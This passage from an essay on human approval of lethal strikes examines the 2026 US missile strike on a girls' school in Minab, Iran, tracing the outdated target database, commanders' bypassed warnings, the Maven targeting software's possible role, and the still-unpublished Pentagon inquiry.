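Some people want a human in the loop even if that person rarely stops a strike, because they think somebody should feel the gravity of a killing. The philosopher Michael Walzer gave a version of this view in 1973, arguing that a political leader who does something terrible for good reasons ought to feel guilty, since the guilt shows that the leader understands the act was terrible. On this view, a state that killed without troubling anyone's conscience would have lost something, even if all its strikes were lawful.

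Walzer was writing about leaders who make the decision, but approval steps often place the moral burden on a captain or an analyst who did not choose the war, the target or the acceptable number of civilian deaths. Approvers may suffer even if they lack the knowledge or power that Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, and their suffering does not protect civilians.

Asking someone to bear this burden is easier to defend if they can see the evidence and refuse safely, and if the commander publicly shares responsibility for the result. Soldiers already accept psychological and physical risks, and a real chance of saving lives could justify one more. If an army wants a person involved only as a mark of respect for the dead, it could choose the commander who ordered the strike, who has a stronger duty to bear the burden.

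Removing the approver would spare that person the burden of approving a killing, but it would not necessarily make the commander feel more responsible. In Caspar's 2018 experiment, some of the felt responsibility disappeared when a computer scrambled the orders.

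## One case followed through: the missile strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school and a pharmacy next door in Minab, in the country's south. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also put the deaths at 157, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Senators wrote in a July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that the reported toll would make this the US military's worst civilian casualty incident since 1991.

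The Americans were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps beside the school. In March, a US official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

Journalists have since traced much of how the strike was approved. Their reporting can be used to check each condition in the earlier formula: whether an unlawful strike reaches an approver, whether the approver recognises it as unlawful and refuses it, and whether the refusal stops the strike. The Pentagon has published no findings, so most of the detail comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

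### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), The New Arab's summary of a CNN report from July. Yuan (2026), in a Chinese-language summary of the same report for Xinhua, adds that images from December 2025 show people playing in the school yard.

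An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, the analyst flagged it in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry, which still described a naval facility. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

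The age of the imagery may not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, three years after the fence appeared. If so, it already showed a separate school, and somebody either missed the change or trusted the label. Yuan's summary, however, gives the age of the intelligence as ten years.

Both MIDB and MARS contained warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before anyone used it, Yuan writes. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

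Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets before the war and during its first weeks, according to Yuan. Analysts who were short of time first updated the entries on missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. That was a reasonable way to protect troops, but it left the entries on buildings for later, even though a building can be turned into a school.

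### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One person approving them one at a time, without sleep, would have had about 86 seconds for each. After a month the total had reached 13,000, or roughly 430 a day, which would still have given that person just over three minutes per target.

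No single person had that job. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Minab base was probably a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers then check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources were describing normal practice, so they could not confirm that these steps were all followed at Minab.

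If twenty reviewers (an invented number) shared the work and each worked for twelve hours, they could spend 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. That is long enough for an internet search, and Reuters reported that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But reviewers would find such a listing only if they looked outside the file. Albergotti points out that people with outdated information, who did not compare old images with current ones, had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

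The error had probably been in the database for years, but the rush removed a late chance to correct it. If 300 of the first 1,000 targets had carried a warning about old data, rechecking them in one twelve-hour shift would have taken 13 analysts at half an hour per target, or 100 analysts at four hours per target. Analysts could also have checked fixed buildings months earlier, when there was less pressure.

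The military may not have had enough people for this. Jack Shanahan is a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. The Pentagon also cut its specialist civilian-harm staff in 2025.

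A warning that appears on hundreds of files is also easy to ignore, especially for a commander under pressure to produce targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### What Maven did

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven's role at Minab is less clear. Albergotti's sources said in March that AI mostly helped with unidentified or moving targets, and that human analysts had probably put the compound on the target list. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)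 cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Both accounts could be right. Maven combines data from many sources, and it can suggest and rank targets. If it drew on a database that still listed the school as a naval facility, it could have recommended the school as a target. An approver could then have mistaken the recommendation for independent confirmation of the database entry.

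Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a more modest role, scanning and summarising documents.

Different software might have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintain the target list. Reviewers can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but only after they notice an anomaly, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for this here. The Decoder mentions automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps as one possibility. Such a check could run on every target and send mismatches to a person. That would raise d, the chance of recognising an unlawful strike, without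 requiring anyone to be braver or more conscientious. The research on automation bias suggests, however, that approvers might stop looking for whatever the software missed.

The main points about the strike differ in how well the evidence supports them:

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | The UN mission's conclusion, and a preliminary US assessment that an unnamed official described |
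| The school had its own fence and entrance by 2016 | Satellite images |
| An analyst flagged the change in 2019 | Los Angeles Times reporting, as The Decoder summarises it |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg reporting, as EconoTimes cites it |
| Staff formally vetted the intelligence before the strike | Unclear |

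### Where the approval process failed

Senior commanders seem to have approved the strike, since Cohen's sources describe them doing so. Retired General Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

But staff may have skipped a more useful check called target vetting, in which they test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. American doctrine makes vetting optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether the review included formal vetting. Because vetting is optional, a strike can receive every required approval without anyone checking the facts that determine whether it is lawful.

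The process failed to identify the building as a school. None of the reporting suggests that the people who approved the strike knew what it was, and military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. The commanders who could have stopped the strike apparently did not know what had changed, and the analyst who knew had no say in the decision. Evidence points to a Tomahawk cruise missile, which has no pilot who might see children and turn away at the last moment.

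Nobody, then, had to decide whether to refuse a strike on a school. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders approved the strikes despite warnings that the intelligence was too old to use without checking. They could have refused every target that nobody had rechecked. Requiring recent evidence that each target was military could have stopped this strike, even if no approver knew that the school existed. When the files are out of date, an approver who waits for proof that a target is civilian will rarely refuse anything.

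The last condition, that a refusal holds, was not tested. The nearest thing to an objection was the analyst's note. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon why it had ignored the analyst's concerns, what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. According to the Los Angeles Times, nobody with authority over this target received the analyst's concerns. If so, a commander with more respect for dissent would have made no difference, but a link between the two systems might have.

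The case tells us very little about deliberate atrocities. The UN mission described recklessness, and the journalists' sources described a mistake, so nobody had to decide whether to refuse an order to kill children. One disaster also isn't enough to estimate d, because the same reviewers may have removed many other schools and clinics from the list.

### Whether the mistake was a crime

In its report of 17 September 2026, the UN mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target, and that it was a war crime. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission did not say enough to make a convincing case.

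If the commanders saw the warnings, had time to check the intelligence and chose not to, the strike looks more like recklessness than an honest mistake. CNN's reporting therefore matters to the legal argument, although its anonymous sources cannot establish what a particular commander saw.

Even if prosecutors proved recklessness, the International Criminal Court might not convict anyone. According to Coco's analysis, someone who honestly believed the building was part of a naval base would have a defence there.

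The mission reached a different finding about a second American strike that day, on a sports complex in Lamerd. It judged that attack disproportionate because the Americans had chosen a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area. To prevent that kind of harm, an approver has to question the choice of weapon as well as the identity of the target.

### Who took the blame

The first explanations focused on intelligence staff. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, published in March, reported that Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A spokesperson for the agency referred questions to the Pentagon. Later that month, Albergotti's sources said AI was not at fault and blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists.

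By July, CNN's sources were blaming senior commanders. Shanahan also held them responsible, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. This explanation is compatible with the March one, since analysts can leave a bad entry in a database and commanders can ignore a warning about it, but the two put the main fault at different ranks. The March version came closer to blame shifting because it drew attention to people who do not approve strikes. Because so many of the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell who was protecting whom.

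Petraeus's remark that a human made the final call rebuts the charge that a machine acted alone, but it doesn't identify that person or show what they could see. The phrase "thousands of people" is no more specific. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That may well be accurate, but it makes each person's share of the blame look small.

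President Trump at first suggested that Iran or another country might have fired the missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Iran has no Tomahawks and that only a few American allies have them. In July, Trump conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

### The unpublished inquiry

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. In March, the Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command has held it since. If so, the command that approved the strikes has controlled when anyone else could read the outside general's report.

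The US official who spoke to Cohen attributed the delay to a need to examine the failures further. Cohen's other sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. The other sources thought leaders feared another embarrassment, because a similar assessment in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

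Hegseth said in March that the investigation would take as long as necessary, according to ProPublica. It was still unpublished in late October, so the public could not learn from it who had approved the strike, whether anyone had faced discipline or what Central Command had changed. Cohen's sources said that even within the military, only a handful of officers could read what the investigators had learned from interviews, though commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid the same mistake.
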